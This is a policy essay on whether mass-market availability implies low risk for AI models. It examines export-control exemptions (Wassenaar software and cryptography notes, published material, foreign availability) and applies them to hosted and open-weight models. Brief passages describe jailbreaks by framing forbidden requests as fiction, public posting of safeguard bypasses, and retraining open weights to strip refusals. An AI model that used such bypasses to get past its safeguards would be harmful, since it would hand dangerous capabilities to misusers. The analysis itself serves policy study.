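# Is mass-market availability a sign that an AI capability is low risk?

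## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Export controls are rules by which a government decides which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. The rules generally make an exception for mass-market items, which are products that a company sells or offers to anyone without restriction. These items are controlled more lightly because the general public can buy or download them. Since anyone can have them, it is easy to mistake the exception for a judgement that they pose little threat to national security.

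It is harder to infer low risk from mass-market availability when the product is an AI model. The American company Anthropic includes its model Claude Fable 5.2 in its Max and Ultra plans, and Pro subscribers can pay for it as they use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Customers need only a credit card to pay. Yet Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, warns that the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are advanced enough that people could misuse them "to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons". A seller has some interest in making its product sound formidable, so the warning proves little by itself. But it does show that a company can sell a model by monthly subscription while describing it as a potential security threat.

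Can a regulator infer anything about how dangerous such a model is from the fact that it is on sale? The question already matters in practice. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government, citing national security, curbed exports of an earlier version, Fable 5, only days after its public release.

### What export control and security review are for

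EXIM's *Export Controls* (2016), a page from the US government's export bank, says export control aims to keep the most sensitive goods and technologies "out of dangerous hands". In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does most of that work. BIS regulates dual-use items, which have both commercial and military uses. Its grounds for requiring a licence include national security, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missile technology and terrorism, but also foreign policy, crime control and short supply at home. Some of those grounds have little to do with how much harm an item could do. An official applying them mostly considers whether it matters that a particular foreign buyer gets the item, and an item can pass that test without being safe.

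Other departments share the work. The State Department licenses weapons and other defence articles. The Treasury runs economic sanctions, the Defense Department helps to evaluate licence applications, and units of Homeland Security and Justice handle criminal penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Export Control Reform Act, passed in 2018, gives the president broad authority, with no expiry date, over dual-use exports. It also requires several agencies to jointly run a process for placing new controls on emerging technologies.

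Most dual-use exports need no licence. Where one is needed, the exporter must obtain it from BIS before shipping, and if BIS refuses, the export cannot go ahead. Whether a licence is needed depends on the item's technical characteristics, the destination country, the buyer and what the buyer will do with the item. A laboratory instrument that needs no licence for export to a hospital in Canada may need one for export to a weapons institute.

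Two features of U.S. export controls matter for AI. First, they cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods, and giving source code to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, as Supply Chain Management Review's *A Primer on the U.S. Export Control Laws* explains. Second, purely commercial items with no obvious military use are subject to the same regulations, though most of them never need a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to Commerce Department Export Controls*.

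Security review is a looser term. Officials examine a product, a company or a transaction for threats to national security, sometimes even when nothing is being exported. In the US, this kind of review is partly voluntary for AI models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes a White House executive order that set up a framework under which companies can share their most advanced models with the government before public release. Officials who receive a model this way can't yet use its popularity with consumers as evidence about its risk, because it isn't on sale.

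### Capability, hazard and risk

Much of the disagreement about whether an AI model is "dangerous" comes from people using the word to mean different things. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the evidence on advanced AI, helps separate these meanings.

A *capability* is a task that a system can perform and how well it performs that task under given conditions. One example is finding unknown security flaws in software. According to TechSpot, Anthropic gave organisations early access to a related model, and they reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems within about two months.

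A capability's *hazard* is the harm that could follow if somebody misused it or if it failed. Flaw-finding can help a defender repair a hospital's computers, and its hazard is that a criminal could use it to break into them.

*Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its probability. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a hazard in which a language model produces text biased against some groups of people. It rates the severity as critical, since several people could come to physical or mental harm, and rates the likelihood separately. A model can carry a severe hazard but a low risk if few people can cause the harm and something stops most of those who try.

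An invented example shows how much the risk from the same model can vary with how it is released. Suppose that one user in a million would attempt a serious attack with the model. A company offers it without protections to 1,000 people, and offers ten million people a version with protections that stop 99 attempts in 100. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.001 among the 1,000 people. Among the ten million, ten attempts are expected and 0.1 succeed. The protected version therefore carries a hundred times the risk of the unprotected one, because so many more people have it. The gap would be wider if the company had checked the 1,000 people first. If somebody then finds a way round the protections and posts it online, the expected number of successful attacks by the public rises from 0.1 to ten, although the model's capabilities haven't changed.

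All else equal, giving more people access to a capability raises the risk. Wide availability can therefore be a sign of low risk only if it is evidence about one of the other factors, such as how bad the harm would be or how well the protections work.

### The kinds of model, and what stands between a user and a capability

A *general-purpose model* is built to do many kinds of task rather than one. The same chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord, repair a program and explain a laboratory procedure, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Export controls are better suited to single-purpose software. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that control lists identify items by technical specifications, and that software is often controlled only if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item. This test is much harder to apply to a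 model meant for nearly any use than to missile guidance code.

How users reach the model matters as much as what it does. A *hosted model* stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send it requests over the internet. Fable 5.2 is a hosted model, so its subscribers never hold a copy. The developer of an *open-weight model* lets anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. For example, anyone with enough hardware can run DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without going through the company. Misuse is harder to prevent and to trace with open-weight models, as IISD, a sustainable development institute, notes in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use, change it, or switch it off, but a developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies people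 have downloaded.

A *safeguard* is a measure that blocks or detects harmful use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they monitor accounts. Some also run classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from answering. If a subscriber asks for code to break into a bank, a classifier can intercept the request before the main model replies.

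A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a user might get forbidden instructions by asking for them as a scene in a novel.

### One model, two products

Safeguards let a company sell one capability in more than one form, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Any paying customer can use Fable, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. They apply through one programme for cybersecurity teams or another for life scientists. When Fable's safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, generally answers instead. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5.

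The published test results reflect the split. Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The company lists only the Mythos scores for cybersecurity and protein design. A regulator who used those scores to describe the consumer product would overstate what an ordinary subscriber can normally get from it. Testing only the consumer product, however, would understate what the model can do, and therefore what a successful jailbreak might release.

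The company split the product because many of the riskiest requests are legitimate when they come from the right people. A hospital's security team and a gang of extortionists may both ask for a working attack on the same software, and the wording may not show who is asking. Checking who the customer is helps the company tell them apart.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company can offer Fable to all users because of its safeguards. If so, Fable's public sale is evidence that Anthropic is confident in those safeguards, but little evidence that the underlying capability is low risk. Releasing an open-weight model, by contrast, comes close to releasing the capability itself, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them to remove the refusals, and the developer can't run a classifier on copies hosted elsewhere.

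### The inference, and a rival reading of the same rule

The argument from availability to safety runs as follows.

1. The item is available to consumers.
2. Dangerous items would have been kept from consumers.
3. So the item is low risk.

Anyone who accepts (1) and (2) has to accept (3), provided "dangerous" means "high risk". The argument depends mostly on (2), which is more plausible than it may look. Companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity, governments can ban products, and customers complain. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic judged its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general sale and gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It said then that it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

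But "dangerous" can mean two things. If it means that the capability is hazardous, Fable 5.2 is a counterexample, because its seller describes the capability as hazardous and sold it with safeguards. If it means that the risk is high even after accounting for access and safeguards, the premise could still be true, but it then assumes that somebody competent assessed that risk. The company that earns money from Fable's release was the first to make that assessment. It may have judged well, but a regulator who relies on premise (2) is relying on that judgement and would want to know how the company reached it.

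Premise (1) is also ambiguous, because "the item" could mean the product or the underlying model. Consumers can buy Fable but not Mythos, so an argument that judges Mythos's abilities from the sale of Fable uses "the item" in two senses.

The inference also has a weaker version, in which (2) reads "dangerous items would usually have been kept from consumers" and (3) reads "so the item is probably low risk". This version is the most worth testing, because nobody sensible thinks that being on sale to consumers guarantees safety, and a rule of thumb with some exceptions can still be useful to an agency that cannot examine every product.

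Another explanation of why export rules are lenient on consumer products doesn't assume that anyone screened the products for danger.

1. The item is available to consumers.
2. Controls on it would not work.
3. So controlling it is futile.

SIPRI's account of the difficulties gives this reading some support. AI models are almost always transferred electronically, which export authorities struggle to detect, so enforcement depends on audits and digital forensics. Brockmann adds that controls could not cover every transfer of widely used models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. This is a separate problem from enforcement, because a control might work and still do more damage than it prevents. Either problem can justify leaving a product uncontrolled without implying that the product is harmless.

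The choice between the two readings makes no practical difference for most consumer goods, such as word processors, which are both harmless and impossible to contain. It matters for items that are hazardous and already widely available. On the first reading, few or no such items exist, and the regulator can turn to other things. On the second, there may be many, and giving up on export control is a reason to put more effort into other defences, such as fixing vulnerable software before attackers reach it.

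The rival reading, that governments cannot contain a mass-market product, may fail for hosted models. Even when millions of people subscribe, every request passes through servers that the seller can close, and Anthropic did suspend access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Whether closing the servers keeps the capability from a determined foreign buyer depends on what else that buyer can get, not on the number of subscribers.

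## How export control and security review treat consumer products

What a company must show to qualify for an exemption partly determines which of those two readings the law supports. People often confuse the different exemptions, although a product can qualify for one and not another. Some remove an item from a control list, others keep it on the list but waive the licence requirement, and one puts it outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

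### Software that anyone can buy

Many countries take their rule for consumer software from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty governments that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. The United States, Russia and most European countries belong, but China does not. Members agreed on the current lists in December 2025, and each puts them into national law at its own pace, according to the group's *Control Lists* page.

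A passage near the front of the dual-use list, the General Software Note, frees software that is "generally available to the public". In the December 2022 edition, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), software has to meet two conditions to count:

1. Retailers sell it from stock, without restriction, whether over the counter, by mail order, electronically or by telephone.
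2. The supplier designed it for users to install without "further substantial support".

The note also exempts software in the public domain and the minimum code a customer needs to install or repair an item whose export a government has already authorised.

Both conditions concern how people buy and install the software, not what it does, so a program that models explosions must meet the same tests as one that edits holiday photographs. The note may still exempt little that is dangerous, but that would be because few companies sell serious weapons software off the shelf, and nobody has to check this before using the exemption.

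The American version, in BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*, uses nearly the same words to different effect. The software stays on the US control list, but a standing permission, called a licence exception, lets exporters send it without a licence to every destination except a small group of countries that the regulations associate with terrorism. Because the software is still controlled, the government can later narrow the exception without first creating a new control.

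EU rules also give subject matter more weight than availability, at least for nuclear software. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) is binding in every member state. In an earlier edition of the list, reproduced by EU Monitor, the exemption for publicly available software covers categories 1 to 9. Nuclear items are in category 0, which has a separate software note that exempts only the minimum code needed to install or repair authorised goods. Controlled reactor software would therefore not become exempt just because a company sold it to anyone through its website.

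### Encryption, where the conditions are stricter

The General Software Note doesn't exempt encryption software from control. That software is tested under the separate Cryptography Note. The Wassenaar list covers products that keep data confidential with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. A symmetric key is a secret number used to both encrypt and decrypt data, and longer keys are harder to guess. Ordinary phones and browsers use keys of 128 bits or more, so without an exemption the list would cover a large share of consumer electronics.

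To qualify, a product must meet the retail-sale and self-installation conditions, and users must not be able to change its encryption easily. The exporter must give the authorities details on request. The product must also be of potential interest to a wide range of people and businesses, and buyers must be able to find out its price and main functions without consulting the vendor, though simply asking the price doesn't count as consulting. The Wassenaar Arrangement lets national authorities consider the quantity sold, the price, the skill a user needs, the typical customers and any "exclusionary practices of the supplier".

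In the United States, encryption hardware is normally classified as 5A002 and encryption software as 5D002. Products that meet the Cryptography Note move to 5A992.c or 5D992.c "based on the way they are sold", according to BIS's *Mass market (Section 740.17)*. National-security and encryption controls then no longer apply, and only an anti-terrorism control remains, so the products can be exported to most countries without a licence. If two companies sold identical programs, one through an app store and the other to a few chosen clients, the programs would fall under different controls. Products sold only to businesses can also qualify as mass-market.

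The strength of the encryption matters less than an outsider might expect. BIS's guidance says that the main licence exception for encryption has no "unexportable" level. What the product is for matters more. BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* describes several kinds of product that cannot have mass-market treatment however widely a company sells them:

- high-capacity network infrastructure, such as equipment that carries encrypted long-distance traffic at 250 megabits per second or more;
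- encryption source code that isn't public;
- products customised for governments, or whose encryption the user can easily change;
- quantum cryptography;
- code-breaking tools, and tools for digital forensics or automated network vulnerability analysis;
- network penetration tools, meaning encryption products "capable of attacking, denying, disrupting or otherwise impairing" networks.

Most of these need a classification request to BIS, and exporters must also report twice a year on sales of those in the regulation's stricter group, according to the agency's *License Exception ENC*.

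The entry for penetration tools comes closer to a test of capability than anything else in the consumer exemptions. A company could sell a million copies of such a tool in an app store for five dollars each, and it still wouldn't qualify as a mass-market item. This matters for AI because breaking into networks is one of the abilities that worry governments most. But the entry covers only encryption products, and a language model isn't obviously one, however good it is at attacking computers.

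Other products can get mass-market treatment only after BIS has reviewed them. These include products that use non-standard cryptography, mostly secret or proprietary methods that no recognised standards body has approved, and products that switch on encryption in something else. The exporter fills in a technical questionnaire, and a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency is based, reviews the request. If thirty days pass without an objection, the exporter may start shipping under the ordinary encryption exception, but the product gets mass-market status only once BIS has classified it.

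For everything else, exporters classify their own products. Until 2021 they also had to list mass-market products in an annual report, but BIS dropped that requirement for most of them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*. For most consumer products, mass-market status now means that the manufacturer decided its product met the criteria. BIS can ask for details afterwards, but an official may never have examined the product, so a regulator who treats the status as a government finding of safety is overinterpreting it.

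### Published software and technology

The exclusion for published material goes further than a licence exception. Published software and technology are not "subject to" the export regulations, which by BIS's definition means they are outside its jurisdiction.

The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* currently treats unclassified software or technology as published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that any individual can buy, and posting on a public website. Material can qualify even if people are charged for it. No one has to file an application or wait for a decision, and the only proof is that the material is available on those terms. An exporter who wrongly treats a controlled item as published has exported it without permission.

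Unlike the mass-market test, the test for published software depends on whether buyers may pass the program on. A boxed program that a shop sells to anyone, under a licence that forbids copying, can be a mass-market item because the shop doesn't restrict who buys it, but it isn't published in the ordinary sense because buyers aren't allowed to pass it on.

Published encryption software is an exception to the rule. It stays under control unless its source code is also public and meets further conditions. Since the 2021 changes, developers who publish source code that uses standard cryptography no longer have to email the government about where it is posted.

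The other exception covers files for making certain firearms, or their frames or receivers. These files remain controlled even after somebody posts them online if they are ready to feed into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. This suggests that the exclusion doesn't rest purely on the idea that governments can't call back what is already public. It also shows that the people who write export rules can make an exception for a specific hazard. They have to name the hazard, however, and the rule lists no comparable file for pathogens or cyberattacks.

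### Items available from foreign sources

Foreign availability is the only one of these tests that requires a real case with evidence. A company whose licence BIS has refused on national-security grounds, or that wants a control lifted, can argue that the customer could simply buy the thing elsewhere. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions, and the company has to meet all of them:

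1. The item is available in fact to the country in question.
2. It comes from a source outside the United States.
3. There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective.
4. Its quality is comparable to that of the controlled item.

The evidence BIS accepts includes sales receipts, shipping documents, foreign catalogues, eyewitness reports, samples and laboratory comparisons. One piece of evidence is rarely enough to establish any of the four conditions. BIS also gathers its own material, including intelligence, and recommends a finding to the Secretary of Commerce. If a company brought the claim, the Secretary has four months to decide. If the claim succeeds, the Secretary lifts the national-security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse. BIS also lifts national-security controls on similar items that are no more advanced.

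Harm is part of this test, but removing a control under it does not certify that the item is safe. For countries on the regulation's restricted list, a control counts as ineffective when it no longer keeps them from items that "would make a significant contribution" to their military potential. The regulation states the futility argument almost word for word, so an item can come off control because these countries can already get it, even if everyone agrees that it is militarily important.

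The President can keep the control anyway by finding that lifting it would damage national security. This override lasts six months and can run for another twelve. Meanwhile, the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the item to get them to stop. If the talks fail, BIS must lift the licence requirement under the regulation, despite the President's finding.

It is hard to say how active this procedure still is. The text refers to COCOM, the Cold War body that came before Wassenaar, and still counts Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the restricted countries, although all three are now Wassenaar members. It also excludes encryption items that were moved from the munitions list in 1996. But the principle remains in the 2018 export control law, which requires the Commerce Department, in section 4813 of the U.S. Code, to have a process for assessing whether comparable foreign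 items make a control ineffective.

### The same idea in other reviews

The 2018 law has a similar exception for emerging technologies. Under section 4817 of the U.S. Code, when the government identifies such a technology, the Secretary "shall not be required to impose" a licence requirement on certain transactions. One is an American company's sale or licensing of a finished item and its associated technology, if the company "generally makes" both available to its customers, distributors or resellers.

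This exception is looser than the mass-market test in one respect, because it refers to the seller's customers rather than the public. A company with twenty carefully chosen clients could argue that it makes its product generally available to all of them. But the exception gives sellers much less. It removes the Secretary's duty to require licences, not the power to require them, so a company relying on it would have no right to export.

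Foreign-investment review borrows directly from export law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States examines foreign purchases of American businesses for security problems. Most filings are voluntary, but the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires the parties to certain deals to file. One exception covers businesses whose sensitive technology could go to the foreign buyer under particular export licence exceptions, including those for mass-market software and for encryption. How a company sells its software can therefore affect whether a foreign purchase of the company must be reported. The committee may still review a deal that the parties did not have to report.

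Federal purchasing rules also waive some requirements for commercial off-the-shelf items, which are products that a company sells in substantial quantities on the open market and offers to the government unmodified. The Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 statute on federal agencies' use of AI, similarly excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. That wording fits a word processor with a writing assistant much better than it fits a chatbot, because a chatbot's AI is the product itself rather than a feature inside it.

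### Three products put through the tests

Suppose an American company makes a free phone app for encrypted messages, a chatbot hosted on servers in the United States that anyone can use for a monthly fee, and an open-weight model posted on a public website with no limits on redistribution. None has a military customer, and the company wants to know what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires of it.

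The messaging app's encryption keys are longer than 56 bits, so the app starts out as a controlled encryption item, and the General Software Note can't release it. The Cryptography Note probably can, because anyone can get the app from an app store and install it without help, and users can't alter the encryption. If the app uses standard methods, the company classifies it as 5D992.c itself, and under the 2021 rule it probably doesn't have to send an annual report.

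The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses almost exactly this case as an example. Once a company has properly classified a mass-market app that is free to download, the app is no longer subject to the export regulations. The company can't skip the classification on the ground that everybody already has the app. If the developers had invented their own secret encryption method, they would have had to submit the app to BIS for review first.

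Foreign availability never comes up, because the company has no licence refusal to contest. The company never has to say whether criminals use the app or how much harder the app makes police work. The rules do screen the app for a few functions, such as breaking into networks, but it has none of them.

**The hosted chatbot.** The first difficulty is identifying the item under review. A customer in Brazil downloads a small app or opens a web page and types questions. The app is consumer software with ordinary encryption, and it passes the mass-market test much as the messaging app did. But the model, which is what a security official would care about, never leaves the server. Nobody sells it from stock and no customer installs it, so the test clears the app but isn't useful for judging the model.

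Under the rule on published material, selling chatbot subscriptions doesn't make the model published, because subscribers buy answers and the company has not made the weights available to anyone, let alone without limits on passing them on. The rule's examples include subscriptions open to any individual, which makes it look more promising, but an answer that one customer receives privately isn't obviously published either.

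The company may not need an exemption. BIS says the regulations impose no obligations on an item unless someone exports, re-exports or transfers it, and a model that stays in Virginia while answering a question from São Paulo has arguably done none of these. The dispute over Fable 5 is partly about whether that argument holds. An exemption would also matter only if a control existed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government later abandoned, would have created a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

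If BIS did control the chatbot and then refused a licence, the company could claim foreign availability. It would need to show that the customer's country could get a model of comparable quality from a foreign source. Independent test results would be good evidence of quality. Quantity would be harder to show, because the regulation suggests proof such as serial production, inventories and spare factory capacity. For a rival hosted service, the nearest equivalent is probably the number of users its data centres can serve.

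The chatbot also raises a problem that the drafters of the Cryptography Note probably did not foresee. If the company checks its customers' identities, turns some of them away and closes accounts that show signs of misuse, it makes the product safer but also begins to restrict sales. A test that favours unrestricted sale gives the company no credit for this screening, and authorities may count it as an exclusionary practice that weighs against mass-market treatment. For this reason, Anthropic's vetted model, Mythos, would have a weaker claim to be a mass-market item than Fable.

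The open-weight model is the simplest of the three. Posting software on a public website is one of the listed ways of publishing it, and if the company puts no limits on redistribution, the weights fall outside the regulations. The company therefore doesn't need to meet the mass-market test, which would have been harder because nobody sells the weights at retail and running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill.

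Some developers release weights under licences that forbid certain uses or limit who may redistribute them. A lawyer could argue that a model released on those terms isn't published, so a developer that tries to limit misuse this way weakens its claim to the exemption for published material.

The exception for gun files gives an odd result when applied to such a model. Suppose the model can write a file for 3D-printing a firearm on request. If somebody posts that file online, it remains subject to export controls, even though those controls don't cover the model that wrote it and could write many more.

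Even after publishing a model, the company may need a licence for some activities. Section 4813 of the U.S. Code requires Americans to get a licence for activities that may support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, even if the items involved are not controlled. The Secretary must refuse the licence if the activity would make a material contribution. An engineer who helped a foreign weapons laboratory adapt the free model would be in serious legal trouble. It is much less clear that the provision covers a company that posts the same weights publicly and helps nobody in particular.

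The open-weight model thus has the clearest exemption, and the hosted chatbot has the weakest claim to one, even though its developer keeps far more control over misuse. This result makes more sense if the tests sort products by whether a government could still restrict them, rather than by risk. Much of the chatbot's difficulty also comes from wording written for boxed products sold in shops.

The table sets the tests side by side.

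| Test | Question to answer | What the exemption does | Does harm enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Software Note | Can anyone buy it at retail and install it without much help? | Takes software off the Wassenaar list; in the US, waives the licence for most destinations | No |
| Cryptography Note (5A992.c and 5D992.c in the US) | The same, and is the encryption hard for users to change? | Removes national-security and encryption controls | In part: the US version shuts out attack, code-breaking and forensic tools |
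| Published (15 CFR 734.7) | Can the public get it and pass it on freely? | Puts it outside the export regulations | Only for gun-making files |
| Foreign availability (15 CFR part 768) | Can the country get enough of a comparable item from a non-US source? | Lifts a national-security control or secures a refused licence | Yes, but a dangerous item can still qualify, and the President's override is temporary |
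| Finished items (50 U.S.C. 4817) | Does the seller generally offer the item to its customers? | Frees the Secretary from having to require a licence | No |
| Foreign-investment filings (31 CFR 800.401) | Could the technology go to the buyer under certain licence exceptions? | Removes the duty to file | Only as far as the licence exception itself considers it |
| Federal purchasing | Is it sold widely and unmodified, or is the AI embedded in a common product? | Removes some purchasing or AI-related requirements | No |

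## Harmless, or only impossible to control: the reasons for the exemptions

The drafters of these tests may have left harm out because they thought consumer products were harmless, or because they had given up on controlling them. They may also have wanted to spare exporters the cost, or worried about censoring people who publish software. Lawmakers and agencies often wrote down their reasons, which changed from one decision to the next.

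### What belongs on a control list

The governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement follow a short set of criteria, first adopted in 1994, when they choose which dual-use goods to control. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), an item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Governments should then also consider:

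- whether countries outside the group can supply the item;
- whether governments can control its export effectively;
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively;
- whether another control regime already covers it.

Only the military criterion concerns what an item can do, and it leaves out harms that aren't military. A program useful only to fraudsters would not meet it, however much money they stole. The other criteria are practical, so governments may leave a militarily important item off the list because they can't stop its export, or because nobody can define it well enough for a customs officer to recognise it.

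The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made some plasma etching machines, which cut circuit patterns into silicon, eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers. The Bureau did this because it had assessed their foreign availability, one of these practical grounds, and the machines were still as useful for making chips as they had been the year before.

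### Encryption from 1996 to 2021

Encryption hides messages from both thieves and the police, and the US government never treated it as harmless. In the 1990s, officials defended controls on strong encryption as necessary for national security, foreign policy and law enforcement. Companies replied that the controls stopped them from selling products that foreigners could already buy elsewhere and kept strong American encryption from legitimate users, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

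In November 1996, shortly before commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, President Clinton found that exporting encryption products could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad (Clinton, 1996, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*). He therefore set aside the foreign-availability rules for these products. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign supply but no longer had to act on it. Clinton added that public disclosure or court review of the facts would expose classified information. His finding is good evidence of what the government believed about encryption, but much weaker evidence that the government was right, because outsiders couldn't check the facts behind it.

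The same order indirectly addresses free speech. Clinton wrote that officials must control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" rather than any informational value. This distinction mattered because Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, had sued the government in 1995, arguing that source code is speech. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case.

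In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, loosened the rules. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) freed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from encryption and national-security controls, once officials had reviewed and classified them. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities as a 56-bit key, and a 128-bit key has about 18 billion billion times as many as a 64-bit key. To qualify for the exemption, a product had to be widely available and its encryption had to be fairly weak, presumably so that a well-equipped government had some hope of breaking it.

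Popularity helped stronger products qualify for a separate category called "retail". Officials judged this by a product's functions, sales volume and distribution, whether users could modify it, and how much support they needed from the seller. After review, a company could export a retail product of any strength even to foreign governments, except those under sanctions or on the US list of terrorism sponsors. Strong products that weren't retail generally needed a licence for government customers. The agency described its review as a way to classify products, not to delay or deny sales, so a product that cleared it had not passed a safety test.

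The United States dropped its 64-bit limit in June 2002, less than two and a half years after adopting it, and after the Wassenaar governments had dropped theirs. Companies could then export mass-market products with longer keys to most countries after a 30-day review. In *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the change would let American companies compete while still protecting national security, and that it expected benefits for privacy, electronic commerce and critical infrastructure. These benefits are a separate reason for an exemption, and it depends little on whether encryption is harmless or impossible to control, because strong encryption makes a bank's customers safer even if criminals use it too.

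Officials came closest to a judgement of low hazard in *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the 30-day wait for most mass-market products and for other encryption products "of lesser national security concern". Companies instead had to register and report once a year. BIS did sort products by what they could do, and for national-security reasons it kept stricter rules for code-breaking tools and products that can attack networks. But "lesser" only compares one encryption product with another, and BIS repeated in the same document that people abroad could use encryption to harm law enforcement and US security. BIS also wanted the change to cut paperwork and keep American products competitive.

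In January 2011, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made an argument that rested more purely on futility. Until then, it had kept some encryption programs under its jurisdiction even when anyone could download them. *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed the object code of many of these programs, the compiled form that a computer runs, from that jurisdiction. BIS reasoned that no rule stopped companies from posting the programs online for any user to download, so removing them would have "no effect on export control policy". A company that posted such a program for anonymous download was not violating the regulations even if somebody in a sanctioned country downloaded it. BIS's reasoning would apply equally to harmless and dangerous programs.

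By 2021 the main concern was paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) that cutting reporting requirements would reduce the burden on exporters while still meeting its security objectives. It expected 60% fewer self-classification reports and 80% fewer notices about published source code. The law firm Goodwin (2021) welcomed the change as a victory for free speech, but BIS didn't give free speech as its reason.

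In none of these decisions did officials argue that encryption was harmless because so many people had it.

### A bill to make availability a legal status

In 2001 the Senate Banking Committee tried to write the futility argument into law for every item under national-security control. Its bill, S. 149, would have created a "mass-market status" and generally removed those controls from items that had it. The Senate Banking Committee's *The Export Administration Act of 2001* (2001) lists what the Secretary of Commerce would have had to consider:

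1. Do companies produce the item in large volume and offer it to many potential buyers?
2. Do they distribute it widely through normal commercial channels?
3. Can they ship it by ordinary commercial means?
4. Can buyers use it for its normal purpose without substantial, specialised service?

None of these relates to what a hostile army could do with the item. The status would also have covered items that were "substantially identical or directly competitive", so a new computer with few sales could qualify because competing computers sold in the millions. Controls imposed for foreign-policy reasons would have stayed in place.

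The committee acknowledged that mass-market goods might have military uses, but argued that their volumes, sales channels and general purposes made them "virtually uncontrollable". Christopher Cox, a congressman who had led an inquiry into China's acquisition of American technology, made the same point in a 1999 hearing. He said that if Chinese intelligence could get into the computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, it could probably get into a Radio Shack in Europe.

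The committee also argued that controls on such goods wasted officials' time and made American exporters less competitive. Donald Hicks, a former Pentagon research chief, testified that the armed forces had come to rely on a commercial technology sector that needed exports to stay healthy. On this view, controls that reduced sales abroad could eventually weaken the military they were meant to protect.

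One witness, James Jarrett, the president of Intel China, did argue that the hazard was low. He said that mass-market products could add to strategic military capability "in only the most generalized way". He had a point, since companies rarely design mass-market products around what a missile engineer needs. But his employer wanted to sell chips in China. A general contribution also isn't necessarily a small one, since a fast computer is useful for weapons design for the same reason that it is useful for almost any calculation.

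The bill would have let the president set aside an item's mass-market status if the item threatened national security, which the committee thought might occasionally happen. The president would have had to make this decision personally and review it every six months. This power had no fixed end, unlike the equivalent power over foreign availability, which would normally have run out after 18 months.

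The committee approved the bill 19–1, with Senator Richard Shelby voting against it. He wanted the president to have complete discretion to override the exemptions, and he thought availability should be one factor but never enough by itself. He also objected to the idea that the United States must sell whatever other countries sell. In his best argument, he wrote that the gains from exports are obvious, immediate and easy to count, while the security risks are often secret, long-term and hard to quantify. An official who balances the two will therefore tend to favour the sale. However, Shelby did not explain how a control would stop Cox's Chinese buyers from buying at the shop in Europe.

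The Bush administration supported the amended bill, and the Senate passed it in September 2001. The House did not, so S. 149's definition of mass-market status never became law. The old export control act had lapsed that August, and presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018.

### Computers that were said to be everywhere

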